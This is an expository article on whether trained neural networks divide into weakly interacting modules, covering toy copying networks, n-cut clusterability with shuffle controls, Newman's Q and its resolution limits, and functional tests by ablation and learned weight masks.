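# Modularity in trained neural networks: do they divide into weakly interacting parts, and why would they?

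## What it means for a trained network to be modular

An artificial neural network is modular to the extent that it divides into parts with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. This idea comes from the study of complex systems in general, and it matches how Salatiello (2026) describes modular systems in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. The organs of an animal and the components of a well-designed machine also fit this description.

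Engineers put modules into machines on purpose, but nobody does this for most neural networks. An automatic training procedure sets a network's millions or billions of parameters, and researchers have to examine the result to find out whether it divides into parts. They disagree, partly because they measure different things and call them all modularity. A module can be a group of neurons or weights, a direction in the network's activity, or a piece of its parameters, as long as it interacts strongly within itself and weakly with the rest of the network.

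### Neurons, weights and training

A network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each kind of object. It does this through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, one per connection, adds the results and a constant offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative sums with zero; tanh maps any sum to a number between −1 and 1. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Because the weights are fixed after training, researchers can search them for modules without any data, but searching the activations requires data because they depend on the input.

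Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct answers, and gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Designers often add regularisation, which discourages something besides wrong answers, such as large weights. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights and L1 the sum of their absolute values, while dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step.

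In ablation, a researcher removes part of a trained network, or replaces that part's activations with uninformative ones, and looks at what the network can no longer do.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the middle, h₁ and h₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. It has no offsets or nonlinear function, and its task is to copy the first input to the first output and the second input to the second output. Three quite different sets of weights do this perfectly. The last three columns give the outputs for the input (6, 4).

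| Network | Middle layer | Outputs | Intact | h₁ removed | h₂ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate paths | h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ | y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂ | (6, 4) | (0, 4) | (6, 0) |
| Weak cross-connections | h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ + 0.1x₁ | y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂ − 0.1h₁ | (6, 4) | (0, 4.6) | (6, −0.6) |
| Fully mixed | h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | y₁ = ½(h₁ + h₂), y₂ = ½(h₁ − h₂) | (6, 4) | (1, −1) | (5, 5) |

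With separate paths, removing h₁ eliminates the first output and leaves the second unchanged, and removing h₂ does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence that two functions rely on separate mechanisms. With weak cross-connections, the pattern mostly holds, but removing h₁ also raises the second output from 4 to 4.6. This increase reflects the coupling between the two paths, which is how much a change inside one module alters what happens inside another. In the fully mixed network, removing either neuron disrupts both outputs.

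All three networks give the same output for every possible input, so we can distinguish them only by examining their internals.

The mixed network also has two modules, but they are directions in its middle layer rather than single neurons, so removing neurons misses them. The first input travels along the direction (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). For this input, the middle layer holds (10, 2), which is 6 × (1, 1) plus 4 × (1, −1). Subtracting everything along (1, 1) leaves (4, −4) and makes the outputs (0, 4). Subtracting everything along (1, −1) instead makes them (6, 0). These are the same results as for separate paths.

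### Structure and function come apart

Structural modularity depends only on the connection weights, not on data or tasks. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) use a structural definition in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, where they cluster neurons so that heavy connections fall inside groups and light ones between them. Functional modularity depends on what the parts do, and a part counts as a functional module if removing it harms one function but not the others.

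The mixed network above is functionally but not structurally modular. All the weights within a layer have the same size, so the wiring doesn't show which neuron belongs with which output. A neuron-by-neuron search can similarly miss functional modules in trained networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back into themselves over time) on eleven cognitive tasks. Two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have nothing in common. In networks of tanh neurons, removing the neurons most active in one task damaged the other so much that the index of double dissociation was 0.00. Removing directions found by rotating the axes instead raised the index to 0.37, and it rose to 0.47 when the axes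 no longer had to be at right angles. Networks with softplus neurons (a smoothed ReLU) scored 0.59 on single neurons, so changing the activation function was enough to make a search among neurons succeed.

A network can also be modular in structure without being modular in function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of 25 neurons, with every connection present inside a group and only a fraction p of the possible connections between groups. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). In the ideal division of labour, each group recognises its own digit and passes a single bit to the other. The usual score for structural modularity, Q, equals (1 − p)/(2(1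 + p)) for such a network, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, which allows at most about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, the groups specialised only weakly. This was true on all three measures used: ablating a group, reading the digits off its activations, and correlating its activations between pairs of examples that shared one digit. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5.

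Groups of neurons can therefore depend on each other even when they have no neurons in common. This is true even of the ideal solution to the digit task. If the one-bit link between the groups were cut, both digits would still be present in the activations, but nothing would determine which one to report. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) argue in *Clustering units in neural networks* that strict separation may even be counterproductive, since distinct functions often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps in finding where it is.

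### Why interpretability depends on the answer

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. Filan and colleagues give the standard reason modules would help, which is that an analyst can inspect each one and then combine the findings into an account of the whole network. This can greatly reduce the work. Suppose a network has ten parts with ten relevant states each. An analyst has a hundred cases to examine if the parts can be studied separately, but ten billion if the effect of each part depends on the states of all the others.

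Real networks, if they are modular at all, will be only approximately so, and conclusions drawn from studying one part alone will be wrong by an amount that depends on the coupling between parts. In the weakly connected network, someone who studied only h₂ would predict a second output of 4.6, when the true value is 4. One such error may be tolerable, but it is much less clear whether these errors stay small when they pass through hundreds of parts.

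Superposition, a complication specific to neural networks, occurs when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so that features share neurons. (A feature is a property of the input, such as a passage being in French.) Three features fit into two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two are active together, reading along the direction of each gives only ½. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together, which is why Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe it as a form of sparse coding. A rotation completely separates the two signals in the mixed network above, but no rotation can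 give three features a neuron each when there are only two neurons. Superposition makes single neurons a poor place to look for modules, but it does not settle whether modules exist. As Saha and colleagues point out, it concerns how features share space, not whether one computation can fail while another continues.

### Modules by design and modules by training

All three small networks copy their inputs perfectly, so the training data alone can't determine which one training produces. The outcome also depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes training end more often at some solutions than at others that fit the training data equally well.

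In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes hard restrictions, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which only rank them. One example fits a high-order polynomial, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, by minimising the misfit plus Σⱼ γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, so the penalty on each coefficient grows with its order. If the data lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through every point, but the line has the lowest sum of misfit and penalty. If the data curve, the model can still use the higher-order terms.

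Regularisation works on the small networks in the same manner, and the choice of penalty matters. Rescale the mixed network so that all eight of its weights have size 1/√2, which changes nothing about what it computes. Its squared weights then sum to 4, and so do those of the network with separate paths. L2 regularisation gives a dead heat. The absolute values sum to about 5.7 for the mixed network and 4 for the separate one, so L1 regularisation favours separation. (The dead heat depends on leaving out the nonlinear function; with ReLU neurons, rotating the middle layer is no longer harmless.)

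Modularity can also be a hard restriction. Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing step sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks, so the division exists before training starts. In a uniform network, where every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, any division has to emerge from training. Most of the interesting disputes concern uniform networks, but building in modules doesn't settle how a network will use them. Rossigneux (2026) notes in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that a network can consist of modules and still represent information redundantly or in an entangled way.

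### Three questions and a rival explanation

People who write about modular networks tend to run three questions together. They need different evidence.

To show that a network has modules, a researcher needs a way of dividing it and a comparison with chance, because a clustering algorithm will find clusters in almost anything. Filan and colleagues compare each network with copies whose weights they have shuffled within each layer. Showing that functional modules exist also requires ablation, and the resulting evidence can be mixed. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed groups of neurons found by clustering and, for comparison, random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clustered groups were unusually important more often than expected by chance, but they were not always more important on average.

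A modular network is not evidence that training favors modularity if every solution to its task is modular. To test for that bias, we have to compare solutions that fit the data equally well, or change the training method while keeping the task fixed. Testing whether modules improve performance on new data requires comparing networks that differ in modularity and in as little else as possible.

Modules can help a network even when training does not produce them. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular tasks ended up non-modular when their neurons had no noise or only additive noise. Networks that started out modular, however, did better on new combinations of familiar elements.

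Another explanation for modules is that they only mirror the structure of the data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that the data can completely determine whether modules form in networks whose activations cannot go below zero and which minimise total activity. Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1, with an average of zero and no correlation. A neuron that adds them needs an offset to keep its activation from going negative. If both variables can be −1 together, that offset is 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the activity penalty. Two separate neurons need an offset of 1 each and add only 2 in total, so separate neurons are better. If the data leave out the cases where both variables are low, so that their sum never drops below −1, the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1 and adds 1 to the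 penalty, so mixing is better. In one of their experiments, deleting a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. Béna and Goodman found a related effect in their own networks, where the groups did not specialise when the two digits were strongly correlated.

Modules that arise this way are still real, and an analyst can still use them, but the reason the network divides into them lies largely in the data. It would be more damaging if the apparent structure involved no learning at all. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, extracted features from the activations, and had another AI model explain what each feature responded to. In many settings the explanations scored about as well as those for the trained models.

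Random networks do not reproduce every sign of modularity, though. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly the features going into a layer's computation affect the features coming out, and finds far fewer strong links in trained language models than in the same models with random weights. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) finds that in six large language models, tasks of one kind, such as social reasoning, rely on overlapping neurons, while tasks of different kinds rely on mostly different ones. Because tasks of one kind also share vocabulary, which might alone explain the overlap, the paper repeats the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of those words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 shows a division between language and everything else, but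 no finer division among formal, physical and social reasoning. If shared vocabulary alone explained the overlap, GPT-2 should show the finer division too. However, GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other six models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning ability.

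## Finding modules in the connection weights

Filan and colleagues searched the weights of image classifiers for modules by treating each network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as lines. They divided each graph into 12 groups of neurons and measured how much connection weight ran between the groups.

### From network to score

A fully connected network can be represented as a graph in which every input pixel, neuron and output is a point. A line joins each pair of points in neighbouring layers and carries the absolute value of their connection weight, so a weight of −3 counts the same as 3. The graph leaves out the offsets.

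Convolutional networks, which are often used for images, need a different method. They slide small grids of weights across the image, and each layer produces a stack of filtered images called channels. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as one point and set the strength of the line between two channels to the sum of the absolute weights in the grid that leads from one to the other. They leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end.

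To score a division of the graph into groups X₁, …, Xₖ, they use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the lines that run from group i to the rest of the graph. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total weight of the lines at each neuron, summed over the neurons in the group. A line inside the group therefore counts twice, once at each end.

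If two groups each have a weight of 9 inside them and a weight of 1 between them, each group's volume is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The weight between the groups is 1/19 of each volume, so the n-cut is 2/19, or about 0.11. If the same total weight is split into 5 inside each group and 9 between them, the volumes are still 19, but the n-cut rises to 18/19, or about 0.95. For the three small networks that copy two inputs to two outputs, grouping each input with its matching middle neuron and output gives an n-cut of 0 for the network with separate paths, about 0.10 for the one with weak cross-connections, and 1 for the fully mixed one.

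The division by volume is there for a practical reason. Without it, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, the cheapest cut often just splits a single point off from everything else. A neuron whose lines have a total weight of 0.5 costs only 0.5 to cut loose. As a group of its own, however, it adds 0.5/0.5 = 1 to the n-cut, the most that any group can add. (Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, so scores from different papers can differ by a factor of two.)

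Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leaves it. If a network with no structure is divided into 12 groups of equal size, a line that starts in one group is equally likely to end in any of the 12, so 11/12 of each group's weight leaves it and the n-cut is 12 × 11/12 = 11. Untrained networks score somewhat below this baseline because the clustering algorithm picks a division with a low n-cut from an enormous number of possible ones. Lines also run only between neighbouring layers, so the algorithm can keep more weight inside groups by putting neighbouring layers together.

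### How spectral clustering picks the groups

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. It assigns each neuron i a number fᵢ and gives each line a penalty equal to its weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends, wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)². If the graph consists of two disconnected pieces, every neuron in one piece can have the number 1 and every neuron in the other 0, and the total penalty is zero. If a few weak lines join the pieces, nearly the same numbers give a small total penalty. The assignments with the lowest total penalties therefore show where the graph is easy to cut.

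These numberings can be computed directly with linear algebra. Let A be the table of line weights and D a diagonal table that holds each neuron's total weight. The total charge for a numbering f is then fᵀLf, where L = D − A is the graph Laplacian. The algorithm of Filan and colleagues takes the 12 eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, so each neuron has 12 coordinates. A standard procedure called k-means then uses these coordinates to sort nearby neurons into 12 groups.

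Von Luxburg stresses that solving the easier problem doesn't guarantee a division close to the best one. On a graph shaped like a ladder with some of its rungs missing, the best cut goes straight across and severs two lines. A close relative of this algorithm cuts the ladder lengthwise and severs every remaining rung, however many there are. A reported n-cut is therefore an upper limit on the lowest n-cut possible, and the network may contain a cleaner division than the one the algorithm found.

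### Comparing a network with its own shuffles

A low n-cut does not by itself show that training arranged the weights into groups. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, the algorithm can get a low score by drawing its boundaries through the small ones, even when the large ones are in random places.

For this reason, Filan and colleagues make 50 copies of each trained network, randomly shuffle the weights within each layer of every copy, and cluster the copies the same way as the original. A network has *absolute clusterability* if its n-cut is low, and *relative clusterability* if its n-cut is lower than those of the shuffled copies. It can have either without the other. If its n-cut is lower than those of all 50 copies, the estimated probability of a result that low by chance is 1/51, or about 2%.

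### Small networks on digits and clothes

Most of the experiments use fully connected networks with four middle layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). Before training, the networks' n-cuts are between 10.2 and 10.4. The networks were trained for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more with pruning, which gradually set 90% of the weights to zero. The table shows the average n-cut over five training runs beside the average for the shuffled copies. The last column gives the number of runs with a lower n-cut than all 50 of their own shuffled copies.

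| Training | MNIST | Shuffled | Fashion-MNIST | Shuffled | Runs below all shuffles (MNIST, Fashion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 9.88 | 10.08 | 5/5, 5/5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 9.70 | 10.05 | 5/5, 5/5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 8.41 | 7.21 | 0/5, 0/5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 9.47 | 9.19 | 1/5, 0/5 |
| No regularisation, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5/5, 5/5 |
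| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5/5, 5/5 |
| L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 9.94 | 4.59 | 0/5, 0/5 |
| L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 8.52 | 8.75 | 3/5, 3/5 |

Without L1 or L2 regularisation, every trained network was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Pruning lowered the n-cut by more than one point, but it lowered the shuffled scores by nearly as much, so most of the drop came from having fewer connections. Dropout widened the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles, especially after pruning. This is surprising, since dropout should encourage each neuron to spread its weight over many inputs in case some disappear.

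Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of surviving connections. The resulting networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so beyond making the networks sparse, pruning must have left a pattern that is easier to divide. The trained networks were more clusterable still, so the sizes of the surviving weights matter too.

With L1 regularisation, the pruned MNIST networks score 10.06 and their shuffles 2.72, which would make the trained networks far *less* modular than chance. This is probably because L1 leaves only a few weights that aren't close to zero. Shuffling scatters them into small fragments that the algorithm can separate by cutting very little connection weight, whereas in a working network they have to form paths from the pixels to the outputs. If so, the shuffled score is low because shuffling breaks these paths, and the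 comparison is little evidence of how the trained network divides up its work.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and this seems right even for the more modular ones. An n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70% of the average group's weight leaves the group, compared with about 77% in the shuffled copies. The share is smaller when networks are divided into fewer groups. With four groups, as in the 2020 version, it is about 46% for pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout, compared with roughly 60% for untrained networks. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the clusters in ordinary trained networks as highly enmeshed.

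The choice of 12 groups usually matters little. Pruned networks also beat their shuffled versions with four, seven or ten groups, but none of 40 networks did with two. With two groups, the original and shuffled networks both had n-cuts of about 0.32, far below the 1 expected of two equal groups in a structureless graph. The two-group split with the lowest n-cut probably separates the early layers from the late ones. The n-cut of such a split depends only on the total weight in each layer, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

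### Clusters appear when the network learns something

Filan and colleagues tested whether gradient descent produces clusters whatever the task by training the same kind of network on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, more than it could memorise. Its accuracy stayed at chance. Before pruning, the n-cut was still about 10.3, as in an untrained network, and after pruning it was almost the same as for the shuffles (9.34 against 9.33). Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference.

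They then cut the data to 3,000 random images, few enough to memorise. Without dropout, the networks learned every label, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions (an average score of 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles, where lower means more clusterable). With dropout, the networks failed to learn most of the labels, and only six of the ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions.

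Networks that memorised random images with random labels, which have no natural parts, were about as clusterable as networks trained without dropout on real images. So at least this mild kind of clustering can come simply from fitting the data, and need not mirror the data's structure. We should therefore be cautious about taking a low n-cut as a sign that a network has found meaningful parts in its task.

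### Convolutional and larger networks

Convolutional networks do not fully follow this pattern. Filan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, with three convolutional layers of 64 channels, on the same two datasets. Their n-cuts before training were 10.90 to 10.95. After training without regularisation, the networks were barely distinguishable from their shuffles, and dropout changed little. L2 regularisation had reduced relative clusterability in the fully connected networks, but it greatly increased it here. The average n-cut on MNIST was 8.05, against 10.25 for the shuffles. Pruning removed this advantage, and no pruned convolutional network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles under any form of regularisation.

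CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, also gives mixed results. The network for this dataset was a version of VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network whose untrained n-cut is between 8.45 and 8.63. Unpruned networks were generally no more clusterable than their shuffles, and those trained without dropout were far less clusterable. With both dropout and pruning, the average n-cut fell to 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffles, and all five runs beat every shuffle. Adding L2 to that combination lowered the average to 6.14, and four of the five runs beat every shuffle. About 53% of a group's weight leaves it in these networks, so they are closer to real separation than the digit classifiers are. However, this result depends on combining dropout with pruning, which engineers seldom do because pruning is not standard practice.

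The 2020 version also tested fully connected networks on shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with four groups and 320 shuffles. Without dropout, only one of the ten pruned networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were *less* clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of the ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. These networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, so a poor fit to the task may have contributed to the erratic scores.

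Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Each scored below at least 99 of 100 shuffles. That sounds like strong evidence, and statistically it is, but the differences are small:

| Network | n-cut | Average of shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
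| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but nearly all of its modularity comes from its design rather than from training. Its designers built it from parallel branches, and its shuffled copies, which keep the branches, score almost the same. The shuffles of large networks also vary very little, so a difference of 1% is enough to put a trained network below almost all of them.

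### Tasks with parts that can run in parallel

If clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things, tasks that favor such a division should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image consists of two narrowed MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images side by side. In the "same" version, both images come from one class, and the network has to name that class. In the "diff" version, the classes are random, and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so a 3 beside a 4 gives 7 and an 8 beside a 5 gives 3. The "diff" version favors processing each half separately and combining the results at the end.

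The prediction held on digits. After pruning, the "diff" networks had an n-cut of 8.46 against 9.18 for their shuffles, a gap of 0.72, while the gap for the "same" networks was only 0.11. On clothing, the gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the "diff" networks had the higher n-cuts. Each of the 20 "diff" networks (pruned and unpruned, on both datasets) had a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 "same" networks. However, the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in parallel structure. Accuracy on new digit pairs was about 99% for "same" and 92% for "diff".

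Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, so placing two images side by side would not encourage separate channels for each. The "stack" datasets instead put the two images into different input channels, like the colour layers of a photograph. The effect was in the same direction but weak. Only four of the 20 "diff" networks scored below all their shuffles, compared with none of the 20 "same" networks.

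A third task, without images, gave a clearer result. The network received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials. Each polynomial is a sum of some of nine terms (1, x, y and so on up to x²y²), so it makes sense to compute each term once and reuse it. Pruned networks without regularisation scored 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles. Even with L1 and L2 regularisation, every pruned network scored better than all its shuffles, so the odd results of those penalties on MNIST seem specific to that task.

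An experiment by Filan and colleagues gives no support to the idea that networks set aside different regions for different kinds of input. If they did, networks trained on a mixture of two datasets should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either one alone. The experiment mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. Pruned networks trained without dropout had an n-cut of 8.88 on digits alone and 7.36 on lines alone. The mixtures landed in between, at 7.96 when both datasets used all ten labels and 8.26 when each had five labels to itself. The test is not decisive, because the line images are artificial.

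### Same function, different graph

The graph simplifies the network, and some of its features have nothing to do with how the network works. In L2-regularised training, n-cuts occasionally fell almost to zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. A network made up of eleven isolated fragments and one huge remainder would have an n-cut of exactly 0, even if the remainder did all the computation and had no divisions. Filan and colleagues retrained the affected networks until their n-cuts were well above zero. This is a reasonable fix, but it means that the L2 results exclude some runs because of their n-cut, which is the same measure the results report.

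A subtler problem affects every network with ReLU neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the graph but not the network's outputs, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. This rescaling also preserves the outputs of the small network with weak cross-connections. Applying it to h₂ there raises the lowest n-cut for two groups from 0.10 to 0.26, and the best division now places the second output with the first path. Rescaling h₂ in the opposite direction lowers the n-cut to 0.03. Rescaling can therefore make the same function look three times more modular or change which modules we find.

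When Filan and colleagues train networks with a penalty that rewards low n-cuts, they hold the size of each neuron's incoming weights fixed, because the penalty could otherwise push training towards rescalings that don't change what the network computes. Their method for measuring ordinary fully connected networks has no such step. L2 regularisation partly constrains each neuron's scale, because the sum of squared weights is smallest when the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size. Without it, the scale depends on the initial weights and the course of training.

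*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* scales each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 before computing the Laplacian, so rescaling a neuron in the layer under study has no effect. It takes the number of modules from the largest jump between successive eigenvalues instead of fixing it in advance. Each disconnected piece produces an eigenvalue of zero, so a network with four separate modules should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1.

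The graph omits information that rescaling cannot restore. A neuron with a very negative offset may never activate on any real input, yet its connections count in full. Two strong connections can cancel each other, but this is lost when the graph uses their absolute values. The fully mixed copying network scores 1, the same as a graph with no structure, even though each of its two signals has its own direction.

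### Newman's Q

The main alternative to the n-cut is Newman's modularity score, Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004 for networks of all kinds, such as friendships and food webs. It compares the connections inside each group with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

Here L is the number of connections in the whole network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of connection ends that belong to the group's members. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if the ends were joined at random. For weighted graphs, sums of weights replace these counts. The worked example with weights of 9, 9 and 1 has a Q of about 0.45, and the one with weights of 5, 5 and 9 has a Q of about 0.03.

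Researchers usually look for the division with the highest Q. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give 0.3 to 0.4 as the usual threshold for real modules, but random graphs can easily exceed it. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of a connection. If the points were divided into seven equal groups chosen in advance, each group would have about 8 internal connections. But there are so many possible divisions that a search typically finds one with about 36 connections inside each group, giving a Q of roughly 0.49. The formula's chance term accounts for random connections without correcting for the search over divisions. Mathematicians have since studied the highest Q in many other kinds of random graph, and McDiarmid and Skerman (2025)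 survey this work in *Modularity and random graphs*.

Q can also miss obvious modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 clusters, each made of five points that all connect to one another. A single connection joins each cluster to the next. The correct division has a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters into pairs raises it to 0.888. In a large enough network, chance alone would put less than one connection on average between two groups, so merging two groups joined by even a single connection raises Q. In a network with L connections, Q may miss modules with fewer than about √(L/2) internal connections. The pruned MNIST networks have about 40,000 connections, so if each counted equally, the limit would be about 140.

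Peixoto (2021) shows in *Modularity maximization considered harmful* that both faults can occur in the same network, with the search for the highest Q merging small real groups and splitting a large one into spurious pieces. Peixoto recommends fitting explicit statistical models of how groups connect, so that researchers identify groups only when the evidence outweighs the added complexity. Researchers still maximise Q for neural networks. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), for example, applies the method to recurrent networks. Q is safer to use when researchers fix the groups beforehand, because there is no search to inflate it. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), researchers trained recurrent networks to keep two predefined groups of neurons informationally separate. The connections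 had a Q of 0.088, compared with about −0.005 under ordinary training. A Q of 0.088 would not be evidence of modules if a search had chosen the groups to maximise it.

The shuffle control gives Filan and colleagues similar protection, because every shuffled copy goes through the same search as the trained network. It helps less with modules whose size doesn't suit the algorithm. The n-cut favours groups with similar volumes, and the algorithm always returns 12 groups, so a module of a few dozen neurons in a network of a thousand may be merged into a larger group with no visible effect on the score.

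## Finding modules by what they do

A group of strongly connected neurons doesn't necessarily have a specific function. To find functional modules, researchers can test what such groups do, or pick a function first and look for the weights that carry it out.

### Testing clusters of neurons

Hod and colleagues first grouped the neurons of image classifiers and then tested what the groups did. They clustered neurons by connection weight, as Filan and colleagues had, and also by how strongly their activations were correlated. They then split each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of neurons. A piece was *important* if removing it reduced accuracy more than removing random neurons did, and *coherent* if its neurons responded to the same thing. In one test of coherence, they generated an image to excite the whole piece as strongly as possible, since neurons that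 respond to related features should be easy to excite together.

The results on importance are mixed because they come from two different scores. The Fisher statistic ranks each cluster against its random groups and computes −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is close to 0 if removing cluster i reduced accuracy more than removing nearly any of its random groups. Chance gives 0.98, and higher scores are stronger evidence that some clusters matter more than random groups. The effect measure averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is the accuracy lost by removing a cluster and μ is the average loss for its random groups, so 1 means no difference. When clustered by weight, VGG-16 trained on ImageNet scored 2.54 and 1.21 respectively. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 1.50 and 0.68, so some of its clusters mattered far more than random neurons but the typical cluster mattered less. The CIFAR-10 network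 therefore seems to have a few critical groups and many dispensable ones.

Neurons in the same cluster generally responded to related features. In networks that added two half-width digits placed side by side, for example, nearly all the first-layer clusters responded to only one half of the image. But the clusters did not generally specialize in particular classes, and removing one tended to hurt the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did.

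Near-duplicate neurons would also cluster together and look coherent, without any division of labour. Hod and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because clusters based on activations, which should group duplicates more easily, did not reliably score higher than clusters based on weights. On CIFAR-10, though, the activation-based clusters had clearly higher coherence scores (1.33 and 1.38, against 0.87 and 1.01), so duplicates may well account for some of the coherence there.

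### Learning a mask for one function

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and searched for the weights needed for one subtask, such as addition in a network that can add and multiply.

The search gives each weight a number lᵢ and keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. At every step, it randomly keeps or removes each weight and runs the remaining network on the subtask. Gradient descent then adjusts the lᵢ to reduce the subtask's loss plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which leads to the removal of weights the subtask doesn't need. The final mask keeps the weights with a probability above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero. The mask can't rescale weights, because that would give the search much more freedom to build a new function.

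If α is too small, unnecessary weights survive and the subtasks seem to share more than they do, while too large an α removes necessary weights. Csordás and colleagues raised α until a mask trained on the full task began to lose accuracy, then lowered it slightly.

They tested each mask on both subtasks, then tested its inverse, which removes exactly the weights the mask keeps. If addition has its own module, the inverse of the addition mask should ruin addition but leave multiplication intact.

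Masks can separate functions that share every neuron. In the fully mixed copying network, removing either middle neuron disrupts both outputs, but the first output needs only the two weights leaving the first input and the two entering the first output. For the input (6, 4), a mask that keeps only these four weights gives (6, 0) and the inverse mask gives (0, 4), which is a perfect double dissociation among the weights.

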